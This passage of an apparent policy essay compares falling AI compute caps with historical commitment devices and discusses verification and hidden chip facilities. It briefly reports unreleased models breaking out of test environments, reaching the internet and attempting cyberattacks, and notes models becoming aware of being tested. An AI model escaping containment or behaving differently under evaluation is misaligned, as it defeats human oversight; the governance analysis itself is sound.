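The overbuilding model shows how this could work for compute. Suppose reviewers care only about safety and would hold the cap at 10^24 FLOP, while companies have built for runs of 10^25. In an ordinary year, overruling the reviewers would reduce governments' loss by 0.17, so a penalty slightly larger than that deters them. In the pandemic described earlier, when idle capacity does three times as much harm, overruling would reduce their loss by 0.90. The reviewers would then raise the cap to about 10^24.34 to avoid being overruled, close to the 10^24.4 under the best plan. Reviewers would always have to do what governments wanted if there were no penalty for overruling them, and would never have to give way if the penalty were prohibitive.

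Penalizing certain choices also has some support in the theory of commitment. Amador and colleagues had concluded that, with two possible levels of need, the best arrangement never requires deliberate waste. Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*, corrected this by showing that waste can be worthwhile because it penalizes some choices, even for people in the greatest need.

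Even with the best-chosen penalty for using it, an escape clause may do worse than a fixed rule. *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses* (Obstfeld, 1991) studies governments that promise a fixed exchange rate but can devalue if they accept a political penalty. If workers expect a devaluation, they demand higher wages, which raises unemployment unless the government devalues. In one example, the best escape clause leads to a devaluation 13.5% of the time and a loss of 1.90, compared with 2.16 under a permanently fixed rate. But the same penalty also allows an outcome in which people expect devaluations 45% of the time, the government devalues that often, and the loss is 2.65.

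Compute caps could have the same problem. Suppose governments face a penalty of 0.25 for overruling reviewers who never give way. If companies expect a cap of 10^24, governments would gain only 0.17 by overruling, as before, so the cap holds. If companies expect 10^24.5 and build for 10^25.5, governments would gain 0.375, so they overrule the reviewers and choose 10^24.5, as the companies expected. A penalty above 0.375 would prevent this but leave less flexibility in a real emergency. Reviewers who gave way a little could also prevent it, because they would raise the cap only to about 10^24.09 and the companies' forecast would be wrong.

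Lohmann argues that the penalty for breaking a commitment has to come from an audience that notices the breach and can punish the government for it. Voters can remove a government, but few of them will follow a complicated excuse. Specialists can tell a justified exception from a bad one but have little power. Germany's Bundesbank had both audiences, so it could regularly miss its money targets and explain why to experts, while voters were ready to punish a government that let inflation get out of control. International bodies rarely have an audience like this. Lohmann attributes the International Monetary Fund's poor record of enforcing its loan conditions partly to inattention among voters in rich countries. For a compute treaty, the most attentive audience would probably be the other governments, which could threaten to suspend their own cuts.

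## Do preset schedules hold in practice?

A preset schedule lasts only as long as the people who could rewrite it leave it alone. Bennett McCallum argued in *Two Fallacies Concerning Central Bank Independence* (1995) that contracts for central bankers leave the motive for breaking a promise in place and "merely relocate it" to the government that has to enforce them. Laws and treaties have the same weakness, because legislatures can repeal laws and governments can amend or leave treaties. A preset decline schedule would take decisions about the compute cap away from reviewers, but the governments that signed it would have the same motive to loosen the cap so that idle data centres could be used.

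McCallum thought promises could still have value. He argued that a central bank can keep average inflation low and still respond to recessions, so it may not need anyone to bind it. Moving the temptation to other people may also help if they act more slowly or lose more by giving in. Several rules have lasted long enough to test this.

### Gold, with an exception for war

Under the gold standard, a government fixed the price of gold in its own currency and promised to exchange notes for gold at that price. If it printed too many notes, people would exchange them for gold and drain its reserves. Britain kept one price from 1717 to 1931, apart from two long suspensions. The United States kept a price of $20.67 an ounce from 1837 to 1933, apart from one long suspension.

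Bordo and Kydland (1992), in *The Gold Standard as a Rule*, argue that the suspensions were part of the rule rather than broken promises. In a major war, a government could stop paying out gold, print money and borrow, as long as it later returned to the old gold price. Lenders who believed this bought war bonds on terms that favored the government, because they expected repayment in gold. When peace came, the government had a strong reason to cheat, because returning to gold with a lower-valued currency would have shrunk its debts and spared the country years of falling prices.

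Britain suspended gold payments in February 1797, when depositors were withdrawing gold and a French invasion seemed possible. The war ended in 1815, but the Bank of England kept asking for more time, and Britain resumed payments at the old price only in 1821. The United States came closer to breaking its promise. Congress began to withdraw its Civil War paper money in 1866, then stopped in 1868 after public protests over falling prices. In 1875 an outgoing Congress set January 1, 1879, as the date for resuming gold payments. The law passed by a majority of one, and the Treasury met the date.

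Under the strict version of the rule, the delay would be the same after every war. The actual delay was about six years after the Napoleonic Wars, almost fourteen after the Civil War, and between six and seven in Britain after the First World War. Bordo and Kydland count the British postponements after 1815 as discretion. Governments therefore kept their promise about the price much better than any promise about the date. This record is discouraging for a compute schedule, which consists largely of dates.

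Bordo and Kydland think the gold standard rule worked partly because it was simple and anyone could see a breach. Governments also wanted to borrow in London, where lenders took gold payments as a sign of sound finances. Sweden put the rule in its constitution, so changing it took two identical votes in parliament with an election in between. When Italy first suspended gold payments, from 1866 to 1883, it paid over two percentage points a year more than France to borrow, and while it was back on gold it paid almost nothing extra. But the better budgets that allowed Italy to return to gold would have reassured lenders anyway. Countries with stable politics and sound budgets may have kept the rule because it was easy for them.

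The gold standard became harder to keep after 1914. The economic historian Barry Eichengreen has stressed that many of the workers who suffered most from falling prices couldn't vote before the First World War but could afterwards. Britain went back to gold at the old price in 1925 and gave it up in 1931. Franklin Roosevelt devalued the dollar in 1933 to raise prices.

Governments could copy a wartime exception for compute caps, but returning to the schedule would be painful. If a cap is due to fall sixfold every year and governments suspend the cut for one year, they must then cut the cap 36-fold at once to get back on schedule. After a two-year suspension, the cut would be 216-fold. Companies would meanwhile have built for the higher cap, so with each year of delay governments would be more tempted to restart the schedule from that level.

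### Argentina's peg

Argentina wrote its rule into an ordinary law. In March 1991, after hyperinflation, Congress fixed the currency at 10,000 australes to the dollar, as Sharma recounts. A new peso worth one dollar replaced the austral in January 1992. Whenever dollars left the country, the central bank had to shrink the money supply to match.

At first the law worked well. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office (2004) reports that prices had been rising by 27% a month in early 1991. Inflation fell to single digits in 1993 and stayed low, and the economy grew by nearly 6% a year until 1998. Then the dollar strengthened, and Brazil devalued its currency in early 1999. Argentina couldn't make its exports cheaper by devaluing the peso, so prices and output fell instead. It defaulted on its debt in December 2001 and abandoned the peg in January 2002, in the fourth year of the slump.

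The law fixed the exchange rate but did not limit the budget, and government debt kept growing. The IMF was supposed to impose some fiscal discipline by lending on condition that Argentina met deficit targets. Argentina missed the targets every year from 1994, and the IMF kept granting waivers. This is close to what McCallum predicted, since the IMF, as the enforcer, also preferred to avoid an immediate crisis.

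Argentina's government made more promises as the peg neared its end. In August 2001, Congress passed a law declaring bank deposits untouchable, but in December the government restricted withdrawals. Nobody had prepared a plan for leaving the peg. IMF staff worried that a leaked discussion of it would start a rush to sell pesos, and the Argentine authorities refused to talk about alternatives. So many Argentines had debts in dollars that leaving the peg was already very expensive by the time it became unavoidable. That expense probably made the peg last longer, and it made the collapse worse.

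The evaluation recommended that the IMF adopt "stop-loss rules", which state at the start of a crisis how to tell that a strategy has failed. The drafters of a compute schedule could include a similar rule. For example, if the measured effective cap differs from its target by more than a factor of ten, governments must recalculate the schedule instead of defending or abandoning it.

### What Federal Reserve officials talk about in recessions

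The Federal Reserve never bound itself to a formula, so its history can't show whether officials would have kept to one. But transcripts of its meetings offer evidence of when officials found the idea of following a rule attractive. *Rules vs. Discretion* (Bordo, Istrefi and Martínez, 2024) searched 333 transcripts from 1976 to 2015 for 47 expressions. Words such as "systematic" and "predictability" counted towards rules, while "flexibility", "pragmatic" and complaints about having to "tie our hands" counted towards discretion.

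Officials talked about discretion throughout the forty years. Talk of rules surged in the mid-1990s, soon after Taylor published his formula. During recessions the balance shifted towards discretion, mainly because officials talked less about rules. They also used discretion words more often, but the increase was too small to rule out chance. Their use of these words rose more clearly when they discussed risk and uncertainty.

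Counting words is a crude way to measure opinions. When the researchers checked a random sample of sentences by hand, they disagreed with the computer's classification about 22% of the time. Still, the pattern suggests that support for rules weakens when following them would be most uncomfortable.

While Alan Greenspan chaired the Federal Reserve, officials talked more about rules when interest rates were higher, and those known for worrying about inflation did so most. Bordo and colleagues suggest that in some periods talking about rules may have been a coded way to ask for tighter policy. Something similar could happen with compute caps. If most people who want a schedule also want a low cap, their opponents will see the schedule as a victory for the other side and try to undo it when they take office.

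### Europe's falling carbon cap

The European Union has run a falling cap on emissions for longer than almost anyone. Power stations, factories, airlines and shipping companies must hand in one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit, and the EU issues fewer allowances each year. In the first trading period, from 2005 to 2007, national governments set their own caps and issued more allowances than companies needed, and the price fell almost to zero.

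The EU then took control of the cap and wrote its decline into law. The yearly cut is a percentage of a fixed baseline, so the cap falls by the same number of tonnes every year.

| Decision | Years | Yearly cut, as a share of the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 law | 2013–2020 | 1.74% |
| 2018 revision | 2021–2023 | 2.2% |
| 2023 revision | 2024–2027 | 4.3% |
| 2023 revision | From 2028 | 4.4% |
| Commission proposal, July 2026 | 2031–2035 | 3.7% |
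| Commission proposal, July 2026 | From 2036 | 1.7% |

Until 2026, every revision to the EU's emissions cap made it fall faster. The 2023 revision aimed to cut emissions under the cap by 62% between 2005 and 2030, according to the European Parliament's *EU Emissions Trading System and market stability reserve*. These revisions are limited evidence that schedules hold, because for years the cap hardly constrained anyone and governments had no reason to loosen it. The recession after 2008 reduced emissions so much that companies had about two billion spare allowances by 2013, and the allowance price fell from close to €30 in 2008 to below €5. The price first passed €100 in 2023, and in 2026 the Commission proposed to slow the cap's decline.

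The EU dealt with the spare allowances by formula. Since 2019, a Market Stability Reserve has adjusted the number of allowances that governments auction. If companies hold well over 833 million spare allowances, the reserve takes in 24% of the surplus each year, and if they hold fewer than 400 million, it releases 100 million. With a surplus of 1.2 billion, for example, governments would auction 288 million fewer allowances. Since 2023, the EU has also cancelled allowances in the reserve above a certain level. By October 2026 it had cancelled more than 3 billion, over three times the planned cap for 2030, without a separate vote each time.

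Politicians have changed the formula repeatedly. They doubled the intake rate from 12% to 24% before the reserve opened. In April 2026 the Commission proposed ending the cancellations, and in July it proposed returning the intake rate to 12% from 2028. Member governments and the European Parliament compromised on October 20, keeping cancellation but raising the threshold for it from 400 million to 700 million allowances, so that fewer are cancelled, as reported in The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026). Parliament approved the deal in November by 403 votes to 78, according to Votemap's *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*.

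The July proposal would also subtract airlines' past demand from the EU's official count of the surplus, lowering it by 173 million allowances. At an intake rate of 12%, that correction could leave about 21 million more allowances on the market in a year. The correction has good technical grounds, and Graichen, Gores and colleagues (2026), in *Out of balance*, think it improves the reserve. An indexed compute cap would go through similar corrections, and outsiders would have to judge each time whether the measure had become more accurate or just more convenient.

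### Why Europe wants to slow the decline

The European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026) makes a reasonable case for the change. Legislators chose the present rate to meet a target for 2030. At that rate, the cap would reach zero around 2040, which is more than EU climate law requires. The Commission also wants to give industry more time, and OPIS's *EU ETS Proposal Softens Carbon Cap Cuts* describes the proposal as a response to industry pressure over energy costs and competitiveness.

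Under the proposal, the cap would approach zero in 2048 instead of 2039. Companies could emit roughly two-thirds more after 2030 than under the present path, as calculated from Graichen and colleagues' cap figures. The proposal also creates allowances outside the cap, including 250 million meant to be sold to pay for removing carbon dioxide from the air. If these and other surplus allowances gradually entered the market, emissions in 2040 could be twice the cap. Governments that would find it embarrassing to raise a cap can still allow more emissions outside it, and they could do the same with a compute cap by granting exemptions.

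Parliament's environment committee voted for a somewhat steeper path than the Commission proposed, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs back stricter carbon trading rules, split with Commission's vision for 2030* (2026). Yearly cuts would start at 3.8% in 2031, then fall to 3.7% in 2034, 2.7% in 2036, and 1.7% in 2039 and 2040. Over the ten years to 2040, they would add up to about 30% of the baseline, compared with 27% under the Commission's proposal. Cuts under both plans would average well below the present rate of 4.4% a year.

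It's hard to say whether this is time inconsistency or an ordinary change of mind. The new rates would start in 2031, more than four years after the Commission proposed them, so companies have some time to adapt. Kydland and Prescott recommended a similar delay, though theirs was only two years. But a steel company may already have built a cleaner plant because it expected allowances to become scarce. If allowances stay plentiful, the plant earns less than the company planned, and competitors that waited do better.

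Hepburn, Helm and Mash had warned of the same problem with carbon taxes. One of their remedies was an independent agency, modelled on a central bank, that would hold carbon policy to its planned path after companies had invested. In 2012, Brunner, Flachsland and Marschinski also considered delegating to an agency, along with putting commitments into law. Britain adopted part of the idea in its Climate Change Act of 2008. A committee of experts recommends a limit on emissions for each five-year period, and Parliament makes it law about twelve years ahead. The committee only advises, so politicians still make the final decision.

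### How the Montreal Protocol sped up

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is the most encouraging precedent for a falling cap. Its modest first schedule required rich countries to freeze their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were common in refrigerators and spray cans, and then halve it by 1998. In 1990 the parties agreed to eliminate these CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

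Expert review made these changes possible without putting the existing schedule at risk. The treaty requires the parties to reassess their limits at least every four years, using reports from panels on atmospheric science, environmental effects, and technology and economics. The technology and economics panel includes engineers from industries that use the chemicals, who know how quickly a factory can switch to substitutes. If the parties don't act on the panels' advice, the existing schedule continues.

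The parties can also tighten a schedule quickly. If they try and fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided it includes majorities of both rich and developing countries. The decision usually binds every party six months after formal notice, without ratification by national parliaments. A country that objects has to comply or leave the treaty. Adding a new chemical is slower because it requires an amendment, which each country must ratify. A compute treaty could similarly allow quick adjustments to the FLOP limit but require full ratification to cover new activities.

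The Montreal Protocol required rich countries to stop using methyl bromide, a pesticide, in 2005, but allowed exemptions for critical uses. The United States obtained exemptions that year for more than a third of its original consumption and reduced them over the following decade, so the schedule slipped in one industry but did not collapse.

The Montreal Protocol had several advantages that a compute cap would lack. Only a few companies made CFCs, and some, notably DuPont, expected to profit from selling substitutes. Once they had invested in those substitutes, they stood to gain from a stricter schedule. The main substitute for a larger training run is a more efficient algorithm, which lets companies build the models that the cap is supposed to prevent. Companies that invest in efficiency might accept a low cap on FLOP, but they would fight any attempt to lower it as they discover better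 algorithms.

Inspectors can also detect banned CFC emissions by measuring the atmosphere, but a secret training run leaves no comparable trace in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell again.

### AI rules so far

AI regulation has a short and discouraging record. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls it "the first living example of a compute threshold". President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. An executive order is an especially weak commitment because the next president can cancel it without anyone else's approval.

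The EU postponed parts of its AI Act even though changing the law required the consent of both Parliament and the member governments. The Act's duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to begin on August 2, 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on July 27, postponed them to December 2, 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028.

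Legislators postponed the deadline because the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply weren't ready. But the postponement rewarded companies that had waited and penalised those that had prepared on time. If companies now expect other dates to move too, they will prepare later and fewer will be ready for the next deadline, which would give legislators another good reason to postpone it.

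These two cases suggest that AI rules don't yet have the kind of support that protected gold payments in Victorian Britain. They don't prove that a compute schedule would fail, because neither involved a falling cap and both rules were only a few years old.

### How treaties end

Finke examined the exit terms of eight arms-control and environmental agreements. The terms mostly cover what happens when a country wants to leave early. None of the agreements specifies what would have to happen for its purpose to be fulfilled and its limits to end.

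| Treaty | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | At least until the end of 1936 | Japan gave notice in 1934 and the treaty lapsed |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years, later made indefinite | North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Unlimited | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | Nobody has left, but Boris Yeltsin admitted a violation |
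| Montreal Protocol (1987) | Unlimited | Nobody has left |
| New START (2010) | 10 years, plus up to 5 | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty has expired |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | Unlimited | The United States has left twice |

Openly leaving an agreement can do less harm than quietly neglecting it. Hardly any countries had left the Paris Agreement by September 2025, but only 57 of its 194 parties had submitted the climate plans due that February. No member withdrew from the biological weapons treaty, but at least one was breaking it.

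For AI, Finke recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for safely relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and social upheaval. The governments would then have to accept those conditions. If they couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A country could also leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest frontier data centre took to build. Finke includes this clause mainly in case a country outside the agreement starts to catch up, and would leave it out if no such country existed.

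The proposal handles uncertainty sensibly, since nobody can write good conditions for relaxing the limits today. But a five-year term has a known end date, and Barro and Gordon's work on reputation suggests that promises weaken as such a date approaches. A company could plan in year three for data centres that open in year six. Any government that wanted the agreement to end could also refuse both the conditions and the extension.

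Finke focuses on when to raise a compute limit and says little about when to lower it. If algorithmic efficiency rose sixfold a year, a constant cap would allow almost 7,800 times as much effective compute after the five years. Better algorithms might therefore loosen the limits in effect while the organisation was still debating how to relax them.

### What the lasting schedules had in common

The gold standard, Europe's carbon cap and the Montreal Protocol each lasted for decades under governments that could have ended them, and in each case inaction kept the rule in force. Europe's cap keeps falling unless Parliament and a large majority of member governments agree to change it, and a Montreal phase-out needs no further decision. Under MIRI's draft treaty, inaction leaves the cap unchanged, so it loosens in effect as algorithms improve, and either the United States or China can veto a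 cut. If the treaty scheduled cuts in advance, the same veto would protect them, because both governments would have to agree to cancel one. McCallum's objection would still apply if both governments wanted a higher cap, but not if only one did.

Outsiders could also tell when any of the three rules had been broken, either without expert help or from measurements that no government controlled. For example, they could see whether a bank still paid out gold at the old price. Compute limits are as clear on paper, but outsiders would need inspectors to tell them whether a company had complied.

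Each rule had influential supporters who gained from keeping it. Bondholders wanted repayment in gold, chemical companies wanted to sell substitutes, and owners of clean factories wanted carbon to stay expensive. Such support wasn't always enough. Millions of Argentines with dollar debts wanted to keep the peg, and it collapsed anyway. Argentina's law, unlike the others, made no provision for bad times. The gold standard had a wartime exception, the Montreal Protocol had exemptions for essential uses, and the carbon market had a reserve that could release allowances. According to the theory of escape clauses, governments may be tempted to overuse exceptions, but the three rules that had them outlasted Argentina's.

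These are only three cases, all famous. Governments may also have kept the rules that suited them and dropped the rest, in which case the rules had little effect. None of the three had to change as fast as a compute cap would. Rich countries banned CFCs completely about nine years after the first agreement, and the carbon cap falls by less than 5% of its baseline each year. If efficiency rose sixfold a year, a compute cap would have to fall by 83% in its first year just to keep the permitted models as capable as before.

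## Where does the comparison with money fail?

Central banks and governments that cap compute both make promises that other people act on, so the case for commitment applies to both. But a central bank can correct its mistakes, see its results within a year or two, act without a rival's consent, and keep its rule indefinitely. Governments that cap compute may have none of these advantages.

### Mistakes that nobody can undo

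A central bank that lets inflation reach 8% can bring it down again by raising interest rates, though people may lose their jobs. But lowering a compute cap doesn't remove any catastrophically dangerous model that a company has already trained under the higher cap.

Deleting a trained model may not help either. Barnett explains that a top open model takes up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and that training routinely leaves copies on many chips. A government could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to a rival. A model that took 10,000 chips to train can run on a few, and *Small models, big threats* (2026) points out that consumer laptops can run many advanced models.

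In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that irreversibility can be a reason to wait for information. Suppose a higher cap would bring benefits worth 1 a year for 20 years, but has a 5% chance of causing harm of 10 a year instead. After a year, everyone will learn which is true, whether or not the cap goes up. Waiting until then, and raising the cap only if the answer is good, is worth 0.95 × 19 = 18.05. If governments could reverse a mistake after the first year, raising the cap immediately would be slightly better, at 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 10 = 18.5. If they couldn't, the harm would last all 20 years, and raising the cap immediately would be worth only 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 200 = 9.

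The example assumes that people learn something by waiting. If training a model is the only way to find out whether it is dangerous, waiting just postpones the same risk.

Irreversibility also limits what reputation can do. In the overbuilding model, reviewers gain 0.17 by relaxing the cap once but lose 0.25 in the next period, when companies no longer trust them. They therefore keep their promise if they weigh the next period at least two-thirds as much as the present one. With one-year periods and a 5% yearly discount rate, they would still keep it if they thought the arrangement had up to a 30% chance of ending before the next review. If companies took three years to change their building plans, the highest chance at which reviewers would keep their promise would drop to about 8% a year. And if a lenient decision led to a catastrophe, any loss of trust would come too late to prevent it.

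All this favours a schedule, since a single lapse by reviewers could let a dangerous model through. The best reply is that better algorithms could allow a company to train the same model within the scheduled cap, and then only somebody with the power to cut the cap at short notice could stop it. Reviewers can also build a reputation with companies over many uneventful reviews before any catastrophe, though a reputation for keeping to a cap doesn't ensure that the cap is low enough to be safe.

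### Twenty quiet years

Statisticians publish inflation figures every month, but nobody can publish a similar figure for the danger from AI. Suppose a cap carries either a 1% or a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year, and governments initially think the two equally likely. The chance of twenty years without a catastrophe would be 82% in the first case and 98% in the second. A central bank would receive 240 monthly inflation figures in that time, while governments that had seen no catastrophe should still think there was a 45% chance that the cap carried the higher risk.

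Tests of AI models fill part of the gap. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, note that nobody yet knows how to make such tests valid, reliable and comprehensive. Pachocki, quoted by Davidmanheim, expects new transformative capabilities as pretraining loss falls further and admits that "we may not be testing for them today". He also expects models to become more aware of being tested and the main auditing methods to work less well.

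Anthropic has acted on forecasts instead. One threshold in its safety policy concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which capabilities improve. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company declared on November 10 that it had met this threshold, based on what it expected from future models. A document dated November 9 had concluded, with some uncertainty, that the company's newest released model did not meet the threshold. Central banks also act on forecasts, but later inflation figures show how wrong those forecasts were. If a cap stops a company from training a model, nobody finds out whether the model would have been dangerous.

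Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the companies divide their compute. These figures would measure the pace of AI development and human control over it rather than danger, but they could help by giving reviewers more regular data between catastrophes and false alarms.

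The main argument for expert review is that reviewers learn things that the people who wrote a schedule couldn't have known. Missing feedback weakens this argument, but defenders of expert review can reply that smaller incidents are informative too. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes several cases in which unreleased models broke out of their test environments, reached the internet and attempted cyberattacks. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI then called for slower development. Reviewers could have lowered the cap in response to these incidents, while a schedule from the year before would have continued unchanged.

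### Rivals who gain from each other's restraint

A central bank that commits to a rule gets the benefit even if no other country does the same. Even the European Central Bank, which serves many countries, controls a single currency whose supply no member government sets. A global compute cap, however, has to bind rival governments, and each may gain by breaking the cap while its rivals comply.

The table gives invented payoffs for the United States and China, with the American payoff first. Higher numbers are better.

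| | China keeps to the cap | China exceeds the cap |
|---|---|---|
| **United States keeps to the cap** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **United States exceeds the cap** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The United States and China face a prisoner's dilemma. If China keeps to the cap, the United States gets 3 by complying and 4 by exceeding it. If China exceeds the cap, the United States gets 0 by complying and 1 by exceeding it. Exceeding the cap is better for the United States either way, and the same is true for China. Both therefore exceed it and get 1 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had complied.

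A commitment by one country doesn't solve the problem. If an unbreakable law forced the United States to comply, China would still get 4 by exceeding the cap and only 3 by complying. The United States would get 0, which is worse than if it had made no commitment. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause might last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the limits elsewhere, a third country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

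A conditional promise works better: each government complies as long as the other does. Suppose each has a probability q of detecting a breach early enough to respond by exceeding the cap as well. The payoff from cheating is then

**4(1 − q) + 1 × q = 4 − 3q**

If q is at least one-third, this is no better than the payoff of 3 from complying. If a government expected a decisive military advantage, worth 10 instead of 4, q would have to be at least 78%.

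The payoffs may also be more favourable than the table assumes. If governments feared their own AI nearly as much as their rival's, exceeding the cap alone might be worth only 2. Each government would then want to comply if the other did, and with these numbers it should comply if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) similarly argues that restraint is rational only if a government is confident enough that the other will also show restraint.

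The United States and China may not value a cap equally. Goldstein and Salib argue that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and want the United States to threaten trade restrictions to get a mutual deal. A cap well below the frontier would remove much of China's objection because the United States would give up its lead, a drawback that Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

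Because the governments are rivals, verification matters more than the choice between a schedule and expert review. Under either, each government needs a good chance of detecting whether the other has exceeded the cap.

### What a published number can do

A schedule makes a breach easier to recognise, but the two sides can still disagree about whether one has occurred. Scher and colleagues argue that numerical limits prevent disputes over vague language, and give the example of the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. In the 1980s the Reagan administration nevertheless accused the Soviet Union of probable violations, based on uncertain seismic measurements. The treaty came into force only in 1990, after the two sides had agreed on better ways to measure explosions.

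Reviewers publish a clear number too, but usually only for the coming year. A schedule also sets the caps for later years, so if a rival builds a training centre far too large for those caps, other governments can tell that it plans to exceed them before it trains anything. A schedule also makes it harder for a government to excuse a breach by claiming that biased reviewers set the limit.

Governments still have to find the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a hidden facility would have to be for outsiders not to detect it. The training times below assume that H100 chips run at their full rated speed, so real runs would take longer.

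| Hidden H100 chips | What outsiders might notice | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Nothing distinctive; fits in a 12-metre container | 4 months | 32 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling equipment like a hospital's | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | Large cooling plant, visible to satellites | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 100,000 | Difficult to conceal even with effort | 3 hours | 12 days |

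In one test, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts, about the size of the 10,000-chip facility, and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that this evidence comes from a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. A government that tried to hide its chips might conceal a larger facility. Perhaps a million of the world's 20 million frontier AI chips are also unaccounted for in public records.

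A container of 100 chips could already exceed a cap of 10^24 FLOP within about four months, but the model would be no better than many that are public today. If efficiency rose sixfold a year, then three years from now the same container could train a model that would take 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train today. Regulators could use the schedule to calculate exactly how far the container had exceeded the cap, but perhaps nobody would know that it existed.

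### Who wins when governments can't agree

The veto rule in MIRI's draft favours whichever leading government wants the looser cap, because the legal cap stays constant by default while efficiency improves.

Suppose one government wants to hold effective compute at 10^24 FLOP and the other would accept 10^25. The legal cap starts at 10^24, and efficiency rises sixfold a year. If the legal cap stays constant by default, the more lenient government can veto every cut for about 15 months, until the effective cap reaches 10^25. If the legal cap instead falls by a factor of six each year by default, the effective cap stays at 10^24 and the stricter government can veto any increase. Which government gets its way therefore depends on the default, even though the voting rule is the same.

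A bad default can eventually produce a larger cut. After two years with a constant legal cap, the effective cap would be 10^25.6. If the lenient government disliked a cap that was too tight as much as one too loose by the same factor, it would accept a proposal to cut the effective cap to about 10^24.4. In 1978 the political economists Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal described how a bad default gives power to whoever makes the proposals. A technical body could exploit this by waiting. But companies could meanwhile train models at up to 36 times the original effective limit, and a later cut would not remove those models.

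The political scientist Fritz Scharpf called a related problem the "joint-decision trap" in 1988. He had noticed that West German and European governments often kept outdated policies because changing them required almost everyone's consent.

Requiring unanimity is one of the best reasons to have a cap that falls by default. The strongest objection is that unanimity can also keep the cap too low. If efficiency stopped improving, or researchers found a reliable way to control dangerous models, the stricter government could still block every increase. The other government might then leave the treaty, which would be worse for both than a somewhat looser cap.

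### When the cap reaches a home computer

A central bank can increase the money supply by 3% a year indefinitely, but a compute cap that keeps falling eventually reaches a level that ordinary hardware can exceed.

Suppose the cap starts at 10^24 FLOP, and a good graphics card for home computers performs 10^14 operations a second, about a tenth as many as an H100. In a year the card performs 3.2 × 10^21 operations, so the cap is initially 317 times higher. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) puts the yearly improvement in computing power per dollar at about 1.3-fold. If graphics cards improve at that rate and the cap falls by a factor of g each year, they meet after

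**t = log(317) / log(1.3g)** years

For a cap that falls threefold each year, that is 4.2 years.

| Yearly fall in the cap | A card running for a year reaches the cap | A card running for a month reaches the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | After 4.2 years | After 6.1 years |
| 6-fold | After 2.8 years | After 4.0 years |
| 10-fold | After 2.2 years | After 3.2 years |
| 50-fold | After 1.4 years | After 2.0 years |

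These dates may be too early in practice, because a home graphics card has too little memory to train a large model easily. The cap may also start well below the effective compute that dangerous models need. If they needed 100 times what the cap allowed, a card would take another 2.2 years to reach that level with efficiency rising sixfold a year.

Governments would eventually have to inspect private computers to enforce the cap. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be morally wrong even if it were. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), Aarne and Petrie expect that recalling graphics cards already in people's homes would be impractical.

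Barnett's paper, published in August 2026, lists this as one of 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. They include the spread of untracked chips, training distributed across many small clusters, the release of a dangerous model, and growing dependence on AI. Barnett considers four reversible, six difficult to reverse, and five almost impossible to reverse. If one home graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, limiting compute would probably no longer work.

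Barnett finds no reliable warning signs before governments pass such a point, and so recommends acting early. Governments could locate existing chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places, develop ways to monitor chips, and require companies to report their models' capabilities. These measures would keep a later cap possible without imposing one now.

Central banks have also reached the limit of their main instrument, the interest rate. When rates approached zero in 2008, several turned to buying bonds and making promises about future rates. But rates later rose, and central banks could cut them again. A compute cap weakened by better algorithms is unlikely to regain its effect in the same way, because people won't forget those algorithms.

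The end point is a reason against treating the schedule as permanent, because somebody has to decide what will replace it. Everyone also knows roughly when the schedule will end, which weakens promises that rely on reputation. But a schedule can include an expiry date, so that governments know how long they have to prepare alternatives. Limits on research could give them more time. If such limits held efficiency gains to 1.5-fold a year, and the cap fell at the same rate, it would take 8.6 years before a home card could reach the cap by running for a year, compared with 2.8 years at the sixfold rate.

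### What is the cap for?

The European Central Bank's founding treaty makes price stability its main objective. Governments have no comparable agreement about the purpose of a compute cap.

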